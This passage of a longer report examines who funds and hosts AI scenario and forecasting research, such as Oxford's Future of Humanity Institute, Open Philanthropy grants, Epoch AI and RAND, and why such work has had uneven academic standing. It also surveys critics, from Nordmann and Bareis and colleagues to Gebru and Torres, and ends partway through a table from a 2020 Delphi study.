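The choice of scenarios can decide which policy looks best, so it matters who employs and funds the people who choose them. Most AI scenario work has come from university centres, independent non-profits, governments and the policy institutes that advise them. A university gives researchers its reputation and access to colleagues, but makes them work under rules written for teaching departments. Non-profits can hire quickly and publish when they like, but most depend on a few donors. Government officials don't need donors, but they answer to ministers.

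### A three-year project that lasted nineteen

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It gave philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists paid positions to study advanced AI when few academic funders would support such questions, though scenario planning was never its main focus. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), a former member, who warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

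For the first few years the institute had a director and three paid researchers. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have done more to satisfy grants than to advance the institute's purpose. The first major project, for example, was a study of the ethics of human enhancement, funded by the European Union. The researchers delivered what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. One member saw a risk that private donors might look at the less relevant papers and decide against giving the money that would have let the institute stop writing them.

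Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute could change direction in a way that few departments would allow. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. By then the institute had held its first conference on AI and hired two technical safety researchers. A related Oxford programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which Sandberg says is widely cited and widely misunderstood.

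FHI hired staff for two or three years at a time because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg defends the practice because it let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates, and he thinks it attracted people who loved the work more than a career. It may also have deterred good researchers who needed a steady income. The policy is hard to reconcile with his main lesson from the institute's success, that research on neglected topics needs stability and that long-term funding is worth more than a large sum.

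The host faculty limited who could apply. Sandberg writes that FHI could hardly ever appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy, and that insisting on conventional academic credentials sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. A philosophy faculty was an awkward employer for work on AI scenarios, which needs people who understand chips, labour markets and diplomacy.

### Money the institute could not spend

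The institute's income changed completely after *Superintelligence*. Sandberg gives most of the figures below, and the last row adds up the eight grants that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, lists in its database:

| Source | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, 2006–2014 | £2.5 million | Starting the institute, then a programme on future technology |
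| Amlin, a reinsurance company, 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | The danger of many insurers relying on the same risk models |
| Private donors, before 2016 | £0.8–1 million | Various |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.8 million | AI research |
| European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy, from 2016 | $20.4 million | AI, biosecurity, training and general support |

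At rough exchange rates for the period, Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of this money and the European Research Council about 7%. (Sandberg gives no figure for the grant on human enhancement, which would raise the public share a little.)

Open Philanthropy's largest award to the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2018, was worth up to £13.3 million, about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given by 2016. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* confirms that the remaining money depended on successful hiring.

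The donor would release the money only for new appointments. Sandberg writes that the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze it, so much of the award went unspent.

Sandberg dates the freeze, which also covered fundraising, to 2020. It must have had exceptions or taken hold gradually, because Open Philanthropy also lists $3.1 million for early-career researchers in 2021, paid through the university. Sandberg describes the last years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He gives the example of a small grant that both the funder and the university had approved, after which the institute still had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into its account. FHI had grown to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2021 its AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university and became an independent organisation. In late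 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said much less about its reasons. A spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, in a statement printed in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The university said in another statement, printed in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. In neither statement did the university respond to the complaint about bureaucracy or criticise the institute's research.

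Cherwell also mentions the outcry in early 2023 over racist comments in a 1996 email by Bostrom, who apologised. The freeze began in 2020, so the outcry cannot have caused it, though it did come before the decision on contracts. The published evidence shows that the relationship broke down years before the closure, but not who was mainly at fault. Sandberg accepts some of the blame, saying that the institute neglected university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal habits after it had grown too large for them.

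### Other universities, other bargains

Cambridge has had two related centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in 2012 with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a general British research charity with no particular view about AI. FHI lacked a large grant from such a funder in its early years. Both Cambridge centres were still running when FHI closed.

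Shahar Avin of the first Cambridge centre spent two years developing the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising with colleagues. He notes that participatory exercises take considerable resources and expertise to run well. A researcher whose contract depends on publishing several papers a year would find it hard to spend that long developing one.

Donors concerned about AI have also funded the Cambridge work. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI* records $280,000 in 2024 for the university's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A university research group is therefore not necessarily independent of the donors who support the non-profits.

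The Finland Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku supports the work on different terms, because it belongs to the field of futures studies. Its researchers teach and practise scenario methods, and AI is one subject among many. Veli Virmajoki, who argued together with Laakkonen that AI scenarios should start from society, works there. Researchers at Turku do not need to persuade colleagues that scenarios are a proper object of research, whereas the Oxford group had to make that case for most of its topics. But a futures studies centre is less likely to have staff who train large models, so it may need outsiders to check the technical parts of a scenario.

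### Faster outside the university

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, became influential with little money. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $450,000, Open Philanthropy more than $180,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $75,000. These listed donations total a little over $700,000 in eight years, about a third of a single grant that Epoch AI received in June 2022.

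The Centre for Future Generations also worked quickly. It designed, reviewed and finished its five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, revising them as AI changed. By contrast, the technology had already advanced by the time the British government published its first set. A year's delay can make a careful scenario less useful than a rougher one published on time.

Non-profits have had to arrange their own criticism. The Centre for Future Generations held structured feedback sessions with outside experts and exchanged ideas with the AI Futures Project. It also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group founded by Convergence Analysis, in which researchers from civil society organisations met regularly to criticise one another's drafts. Such reviewers are knowledgeable and available at short notice, but no independent party chooses them, and they have little power to stop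 publication. Journal editors can stop publication, but their referees rarely check code line by line. Either group of reviewers might have missed the error that moved the AI 2027 timelines forecast forward by about nine months.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published Seth Baum's response on the probability of existential catastrophe, has also worked outside any university, as has Forethought, where Tom Davidson moved after building his takeoff model at Open Philanthropy. In a testimonial for Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls it "basically a spiritual successor" to FHI and to the foundation team that investigated such questions. Much of the work on this subject once done at Oxford now continues in organisations that don't answer to a university faculty.

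Epoch AI supports itself partly through paid work. Its *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, for the British government and the European Union's AI Office, and for investment firms. These clients also provide technical feedback, but some would benefit if Epoch AI's measurements made their products look good. Epoch AI responds that it wants full editorial control over anything it publishes, discloses sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its partners. It also refuses to lobby or recommend policies.

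Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It explains that gains would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives a producer of AI forecasts a financial interest in rapid AI progress. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, so the interest may be small, but readers would need to know the amount to judge.

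### Public money and policy institutes

Government scenario teams avoid dependence on private donors. The Government Office for Science can call on the AI Security Institute and other departments, and officials are likely to see its work because it is written for them. The OECD, which gets most of its budget from member governments, has also explored possible AI trajectories to 2030. Avin welcomes such exercises because they have a democratic mandate and bring experts close to accountable decision-makers. He adds that AI is a global problem, which limits what any one country's strategy can achieve.

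Public-sector teams have their own constraints. The British scenarios, for example, leave out new government action, which makes them useful for testing policies but also spares officials from publishing a scenario in which their own ministers fail. A non-profit can publish such a scenario without seeking approval.

RAND is somewhere between a public body and a charity. It does a great deal of work for governments, but it has also taken large gifts for work on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October. Two later gifts were worth $2.5 million (*RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*) and $6 million (*RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*). The four gifts total $24.5 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave FHI.

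The foundation let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend all of the money. He used it for a policy training programme, a graduate school and a centre for the study of China as well as for research on technology, so only part of it could have supported forecasts or scenarios. This arrangement gives a grantee more freedom than most research grants do. But the foundation praised Matheny's earlier work when it made the first gift, and a funder can influence how its money is spent by choosing a recipient whose judgement it shares.

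RAND's report on forecasting AGI came from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Sarma and colleagues began the work on their own initiative, using operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND says clients and donors do not influence its findings, and it has a formal quality-assurance process and a mandatory disclosure policy. The report's reviewers included Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts it discusses, and Arvind Narayanan, who disputes the idea of a rapid takeoff. Including reviewers who disagree is a better safeguard than choosing only sympathetic ones, but outsiders cannot see which comments changed the text.

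### How much comes from one foundation?

Epoch AI publishes its donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's grants from June 2022 to October 2026 total about $47.8 million, including the latest grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. All other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so one foundation supplied roughly 96% of the listed money. The foundation's share of Epoch AI's whole budget must be lower, because these figures exclude smaller donations and paid work for companies and governments.

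No comparable total exists for scenario work, which makes up a small part of AI safety funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what private funders gave to AI safety as a whole:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
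| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total, and its estimated share for 2026 is a little over half. Many of the figures are guesses and some grants may be counted twice, but Coefficient Giving would still be far ahead if any of the smaller entries were halved or doubled. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

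Tallinn is the other recurring donor. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, distributed about $34 million that year, 86% of it to AI. Unusually, three separate sets of judges recommended how to spend Tallinn's money, so an applicant rejected by one could still win support from another. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project from the main track, $361,000 from the "freedom" track and nothing from the "fairness" track. The fairness track instead recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which got nothing from the other two.

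The Long-Term Future Fund, a small donor that made grants to individuals and new projects, is closing. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, its successor will concentrate on AI safety and governance and also support forecasting. The new fund's organisers expect a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and fear that too few organisations exist to use it well. FHI's experience suggests they are right to worry, since it received money faster than its host could hire.

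### Can a donor shape a scenario without asking?

A donor can influence a field by choosing whom to fund, even if it never tells anyone what to write. For example, ten teams might want to produce AI scenarios, of which five expect transformative AI within ten years and five do not. A foundation worried about AI might consider the first group's work more urgent, and fund four teams from that group and one from the other. Four of the five published scenarios would then have AI arriving soon, although the original ten teams were evenly divided. Policies on editorial independence cannot prevent this, because the donor chooses the teams before they start writing.

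Researchers may hesitate to criticise an organisation that they hope will renew their grant, and independent checking becomes harder when one donor funds many of the people qualified to do it. Open Philanthropy published Cotra's model of AI timelines and Davidson's model of takeoff. It also funded Epoch AI, which built the interactive version of Davidson's model, and gave millions to RAND, whose researchers later reviewed both models. None of this is improper, but a reader who treats the three organisations' publications as independent will overestimate how much separate evidence there is.

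Grantees have a good reply to the critics, which FHI's history supports. Academic funders with fixed requirements and a reinsurance company drew its researchers away from their chosen questions, and Sandberg admits that the company's problem was not a natural fit. He writes that Open Philanthropy's unrestricted support let the institute expand where its members thought they could do the most good. But he also describes the foundation as aligned with the institute's mission, which fits the critics' point that a donor doesn't need to impose conditions if it picks people who already agree with it.

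The results offer some evidence that funders did not dictate conclusions. Open Philanthropy paid for the Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which did little to improve the reputation of AI forecasting. The RAND review found no independent replication of either model that Open Philanthropy had published. Tallinn's fund has supported both AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey estimated that machines would outperform people at every task in 2047, and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario set takeoff in 2027. The gap between these dates suggests that the fund was not paying for a particular forecast.

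However, these disagreements are mostly about when advanced AI will arrive and how well anyone can predict it. They provide little evidence about whether the donors have drawn too much attention to extreme futures and too little to slower harms, such as AI gradually making public services worse. Testing that would require knowing which proposals the foundations rejected. If the foundations published anonymous summaries of rejected applications, outsiders could see whether groups expecting slow progress seldom applied or were often rejected.

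Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting relies on too few methods and disciplines, and they want American research agencies to bring in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They also recommend that universities, governments and civil society each build the capacity to check influential models, so that it survives if one institution closes or loses its funding. Public agencies would bring their own deadlines and political pressures, as FHI found with its European grants, but those pressures would at least differ from a foundation's.

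They add that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but new funding may make that independence harder to maintain. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 by the bulletin's count and may give $250 million in 2026. If some of that money reaches scenario researchers, they will depend less on Coefficient Giving but will be taking money from a part-owner of a company that appears in their scenarios.

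## Why has the work had uneven academic standing?

Donor funding supported this work but did not guarantee that other academics would accept it. Some AI scenarios and forecasts have passed peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before publication. Many of the most influential have not, and some scholars think the whole subject is too speculative to deserve the attention it gets.

### Where the work appears

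According to Sarma and colleagues, most of the literature on forecasting AGI appears on research organisations' blogs, online forums and forecasting platforms, and in independently published reports. The reference list of their opening chapter gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of the nine entries that make or review forecasts about AI, two appeared in journals and one in an academic book. The other six, including Cotra's Biological Anchors and Davidson's takeoff model, appeared on forums, blogs and organisations' own websites. This is a small sample chosen by one team, but the team was looking for the work that drives discussion in the field.

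The two journal papers are a 2014 review of famous AI predictions and the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates, and kept 81 after removing papers that only touched on the subject. They included only peer-reviewed work, partly because an earlier review had found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. The 81 papers can't be used as a count of AI scenarios, because many are philosophical arguments and the search would have missed any survey or economic model that never uses a phrase such as "existential risk".

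Computer scientists who use scenarios publish mainly at conferences. Of the 59 papers reviewed by Barnett and colleagues, 29 came from three conferences on how people use and design technology, and no more than two came from any one journal. Most of that work concerns particular products. Scenario research in general has its own journals, such as *Futures*, which published the 2025 review of Delphi studies on AI.

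So academic publishing has been at least partly open to this work. The Future of Humanity Institute also produced dozens of journal papers in its first two years, long before Oxford closed it. That leaves the question of why the detailed scenarios and the models of timelines and takeoff were mostly not published in academic venues.

### Slow journals and fast systems

Slow publication is the best-supported explanation. While Sarma and colleagues were writing their report, four leading AI companies released major new models within 25 days. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment first published in January 2025, needed two updates that year. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2023, and the journal version came out about two years later. That delay matters because the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task had moved by 13 years between one survey and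 the next.

Readers also continue to encounter old estimates. Several of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed cite a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, a date from the 2016 survey. Citing it was reasonable in 2020, for example, but someone who reads such a paper today gets a date 14 years later than the 2023 estimate.

Journals cause only part of the delay. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024 and published in January 2026, 16 months later. They submitted the paper in August 2025, so the journal accounts for only about five of those months. The AI 2027 team did not have to wait for referees, but still took more than a year to go from first draft to publication.

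Speed also cannot explain why authors don't submit their work to a journal afterwards. AI Impacts released its results long before the journal version appeared, and economists routinely circulate working papers before submitting them to journals. Cotra and Davidson could also have released their reports first and submitted them to a journal later.

### Five other explanations

Bareis and colleagues write that futures in which AI escapes control can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Referees likewise cannot check a claim about 2035, but they usually ask whether the method supports the conclusion, not whether the forecast is true. They can check what people answered in a survey or what follows from an economic model's equations. A story like AI 2027 gives them much less to check, apart from its supplements. This difference would explain the uneven standing,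 and the publication record fits that explanation fairly well, but it remains an inference because nobody has published the referees' reports that would confirm it.

There is some direct evidence that scenario research on advanced AI lacks a home discipline. Bareis and colleagues found that computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the papers they studied, that a few philosophers were the main points of reference, and that the social sciences were almost absent. Barnett and colleagues describe scenario research as fragmented, with no shared vocabulary, so someone who knows "speculative design" may never come across "scenario planning". An editor who receives a paper about chips, wages and diplomacy needs three kinds of referee, and each may find the parts outside their own field naive. Even futures studies, the most natural home, would need outside referees for the technical parts.

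Career incentives probably contribute too. Bareis and colleagues point out that universities use measures drawn from Scopus and Web of Science to hire staff, attract funding and compete in rankings. Forum posts don't count in those measures, however many policymakers read them, so young academics who want to advance have a reason to write something else. Low standing could then sustain itself, because if people who specialize in studying the future have little prestige, the public will listen to people who earned theirs in another subject. This is plausible but remains conjecture. One could test it by following researchers with similar records and comparing tenure rates between those who took up AI scenarios and those who didn't.

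The older doubt about whether anyone can study the future scientifically is easy to document. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar, argues in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of AI speculation, that the arrival of AGI would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate a prediction of it against past cases. Grba also reports that critics of existential risk studies call the field pseudoscientific because it relies on things nobody can predict. It is much harder to show that this doubt keeps papers out of journals. Chermack and colleagues found that much of the literature on business scenarios also appears outside the leading management journals, which suggests that the method had a prestige problem before it was applied to AI.

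Finally, some authors may have preferred forums to journals. A forum post reaches AI developers within a day, and it can attract a critic like titotal, who examined the AI 2027 timelines model in more detail than most referees would. If this preference was the main cause, journals would have received few such papers, rather than receiving many and rejecting them out of prejudice. Without figures on submissions, it is impossible to tell which happened.

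### Nordmann and the vanishing "if"

Most of these explanations concern how academic life works, but other critics object to speculation in principle. One of the most careful versions of this objection predates the current interest in AI. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised ethicists who debated nanotechnology and human enhancement. In its main example, an argument begins with the claim that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. It ends with the accusation that anyone who now questions the research is complicit in murder. The "if" needs evidence, but by the end people have stopped asking for it. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

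A trend line can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentration alone. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the minutes, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

The 2020 date depends on the shape of the curve. Assume​d here are a 2006 date for the second figure and an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits on the same scale. If patients gained the same number of bits every year, they would reach 173 bits a minute in 2020, which is about 22 letters. If the rate instead kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would reach the speed of speech around the end of 2012, so neither assumption about growth gives 2020. Nordmann's deeper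 objection is that spelling by concentration may not lead to transmitting thoughts at all, so there may be no trend to extend. Critics of the AI 2027 timelines model made both kinds of complaint, questioning the shape of the curve and whether longer coding tasks lead to the ability that matters.

Nordmann discusses AI in his response to a 2006 essay by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as moving from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", and compares it to the way creationists exploit gaps in the proof of evolution. The comparison seems unfair, because Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, which is all an exploratory scenario requires, and he gives no probability in the passage Nordmann quotes. But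 Nordmann is right that this form of argument would justify considering almost any technology, since very few are certain to be absent in 2050.

He contrasts this with climate change, where people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. They did not start with the ethics of living under water. Applied to AI, this approach would mean putting less effort into how to live with superintelligence and more into checking whether the trends that lead to it are continuing, which is roughly what Epoch AI and METR do.

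Nordmann is more open to scenarios than his title suggests. He thinks philosophers may use improbable stories to explore what people value, provided nobody takes them for foresight. He also suggests telling reasonable extrapolations from idle ones by asking whether the vision justifies research that somebody is funding now. AGI easily passes this test. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute, complains that large technology companies are investing heavily in AGI while their chief executives promise a utopia. By Nordmann's test, then, critics have good reason to examine the companies' vision of the future, but they would be examining what it demands of people today and would not need to predict what will happen in 2035.

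### Why speculate at all?

Defenders of speculative ethics replied that Nordmann's remedy would do more harm than the speculation he criticized. If ethicists wait until a technology arrives, scientists get no guidance while they can still change course, and ethicists have to abandon some of their most important projects. On this view, whether people work on what is most valuable matters more than how much they speculate, and an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

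This reply succeeds against a ban on speculation, but it leaves open how much effort any particular scenario should get. Suppose one danger is certain to harm 50,000 people, and another has a 2% chance of harming 10 million. The expected harm from the second is 200,000 people, so by this measure it deserves more attention even though it will probably never happen. But if the true chance is 0.02%, the expected harm falls to 2,000 and the ranking reverses. Grba notes more generally that expected value is hard to apply rigorously when there is little information about the probabilities.

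Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, distinguish three kinds of speculation: the kind that sheds new light on a present problem, the kind that prepares for practical work, and the kind that has no practical aim. They warn against judging all of it by its impact. The same distinction would help in assessing AI scenarios. A role-play that trains officials and a thought experiment about machine minds both concern the future but have little else in common, so a referee who applies one standard to both will be unfair to one of them.

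### The critics of AI speculation

Bareis and colleagues examined the assumptions behind the 81 papers in their sample. They found the result disconcerting, because they had expected the standards of indexed journals to guarantee careful argument. A considerable share of the papers tie dangerous AI to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state, and tend to assume that machines will acquire it. Many calculate probabilities and dates for unprecedented events. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5% and assumes that it would endanger humanity as soon as it existed.

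The strongest finding by Bareis and colleagues is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, politics and infrastructure that advanced AI would depend on. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argues that predictions of runaway growth ignore physical limits and falling research productivity. Bareis and colleagues add that no paper started from a financial bubble or a struggle over chips. They advise readers to ask whether an AI future takes account of such things and who gains from drawing attention to it.

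But these are the very subjects that the better scenarios outside the journals cover. The Centre for Future Generations starts its Plateau scenario with investors losing interest in AI. AI 2027 came with a supplement on computing power, and the GATE model links investment to output year by year. By restricting themselves to peer-reviewed papers, Bareis and colleagues excluded the work that best answers their main complaint. Their finding is still damaging, though mainly to the idea that peer review separates careful work on AI futures from careless work. (Their own referees missed a slip, since the article credits the computer victory at Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German company, instead of AlphaGo.)

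Consciousness is also less central to the case for concern than their sample suggests. Grba summarises the argument of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries about a system that pursues a fixed goal very efficiently and ignores everything people forgot to mention. This argument does not require the system to be conscious, so a scenario based on it can leave out sentience.

Grba's own criticism is broader and much angrier. He argues that speculation about AGI mixes science fiction, religious longing and business interests, and that nobody can measure progress towards superintelligence without a precise definition of intelligence. He also accuses leading companies of using the danger for their own benefit. A company that warns of catastrophe and proposes licences for a few responsible developers is asking the government to keep out its competitors. The accusation deserves to be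 taken seriously, because a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Scenario writers can avoid defining intelligence by listing the tasks AI could do, as the British government did for 2030. Grba objects that a program built to pursue one goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom answers in *Superintelligence* that it wouldn't need to, because control over resources is useful for achieving almost any goal. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence. His conviction is evidence about the movement's judgement of people, but not about how soon AI will automate research.

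### Where do the ideas come from?

The most serious accusation comes from Gebru and Torres, who argue in a 2024 paper in *First Monday* that the values behind the drive to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven connected ideologies, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). In their view, racist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety.

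TIME reports that Gebru's institute also studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, on whom the technology industry depends. This helps explain the institute's other line of research, since someone who studies these workers has reason to resent the attention given to machines that nobody has built.

People who work on AI risk can answer that the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. What Bostrom wrote in a 1996 email, for example, doesn't affect whether AI systems can speed up AI research. The label also covers people who want opposite things. AI 2027 is largely a warning against a race to superintelligence, while others grouped under the label want to go faster. Bareis and colleagues, for example, list the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought existential risk into American policymaking, although he has argued publicly against such fears.

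The argument about origins is stronger when applied to goals, because anyone writing a normative scenario must first decide what counts as a good future. Bostrom defined existential risk to include any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a peaceful and fair society that stopped developing new technology would count as a catastrophe. Grba and others are right to point out how much this assumes. But the critics do not always describe longtermism consistently. Bareis and colleagues say it holds that possible future people are more valuable than those alive now, whereas Grba says it treats their lives as morally equal and holds that the future matters more only because it could contain so many people.

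### Criticism from inside the field

Two researchers who had worked in the field's own institutions, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, raised similar objections in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that counts the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. According to Grba, they argued that this approach dominated the study of existential risk even though few people share its values. Most scholars in the field were white men from rich countries, working at well-funded universities and foundations.

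Cremer and Kemp thought this homogeneity could cause practical harm. A group that misjudges the future may overlook some routes to disaster, waste money on others, and recommend measures that are themselves dangerous. A system that Bostrom described in 2019 may be an example. To guard against inventions that could destroy civilisation, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, officials would watch for trouble, and AI would monitor the officials. A government could use the same system to spy on its citizens even if it weren't worried about such inventions.

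*Democratising Risk* objects to who chooses the futures and by what standard, not to thinking ahead about AI. In the same year, Cremer, who co-wrote it, published a peer-reviewed paper with Jess Whittlestone on early warning signs of AI progress, with democratic governance in its title. Scenario teams have partly responded to the objection, whether or not they had read it, through work such as the library scenarios and the stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected. Such wide participation is still rare in work on takeoff and timelines.

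Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field dismissed the option of stopping or giving up dangerous technologies as infeasible. That complaint is now dated, since in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems.

### What changed in 2023?

Politicians soon repeated such warnings. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gathered signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. The same non-profit helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but the governor rejected it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the models the bill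 targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which is a clear example of what Nordmann complained about.

Less dramatic changes may last longer. The British government built its first AI scenarios in 2023, and economists have published many models of AI and the economy since Korinek and Suh published theirs in 2024. In computing, Barnett and colleagues found an average of two scenario papers a year on emerging technologies between 2015 and 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, too late to explain the start of that rise.

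Better methods cannot explain much of the political change, because most of the improvements came later. When the warnings reached parliaments in 2023, politicians were reacting to ChatGPT and to the people who had signed the letters. AI forecasts still had a poor record then, and the AI Futures Project had not yet published AI 2027 or graded its predictions.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who earned their reputations by developing the technology, not by forecasting its effects. Bareis and colleagues worry about the effect on scientific authority when the most celebrated researchers make the boldest claims. The public has reason to listen to these researchers, since knowing how a system works is relevant to judging what it might do next. But their reputations don't make scenario writers' methods more credible, and the one-sentence statement they signed contains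 no scenario to assess.

Among economists, methods probably matter more. A model like Korinek and Suh's uses equations that any growth economist can follow, so colleagues can dispute its assumptions without first deciding whether AGI is a respectable subject. Economists already had these methods and standards for judging the results, and events gave them a reason to take up the question.

Interest that depends on events can also fade. Sarma and colleagues expect that if AI stagnated for a long time, attention would shift from when AGI will arrive to innovation policy and competitiveness. Researchers who rely on public excitement would then lose their audience, while those with a place in an established discipline could probably continue their work.

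## Would a more organised field do more rigorous work?

Economists could start studying advanced AI quickly because they already had shared methods and standards. Most people who forecast AI or write scenarios about it lack these. Some of them want to change that through field-building, which means deliberately giving a research area common methods, data, training, venues and jobs. Researchers have made detailed proposals for this at least twice, in 2020 and 2026.

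### What experts asked for in 2020

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the Delphi method to choose research topics instead of to make a forecast. They invited 32 people, most of whom had worked in economics or on forecasting technology or AI. Fifteen answered four open questions, including which problems and methods researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged duplicate answers, grouped the questions under ten topics and sent everything back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then rated the questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Some of the average scores were:

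| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Question: how best to validate forecasts | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| Question: how to use forecasts to inform decisions | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Question: the most plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Question: the most probable scenarios for AI development | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| *Average of all questions* | 3.83 | 3.35 |
| Method: combining statistics with judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
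| Method: scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Method: forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Method: simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| *Average of all methods* | 3.64 | 3.88 |

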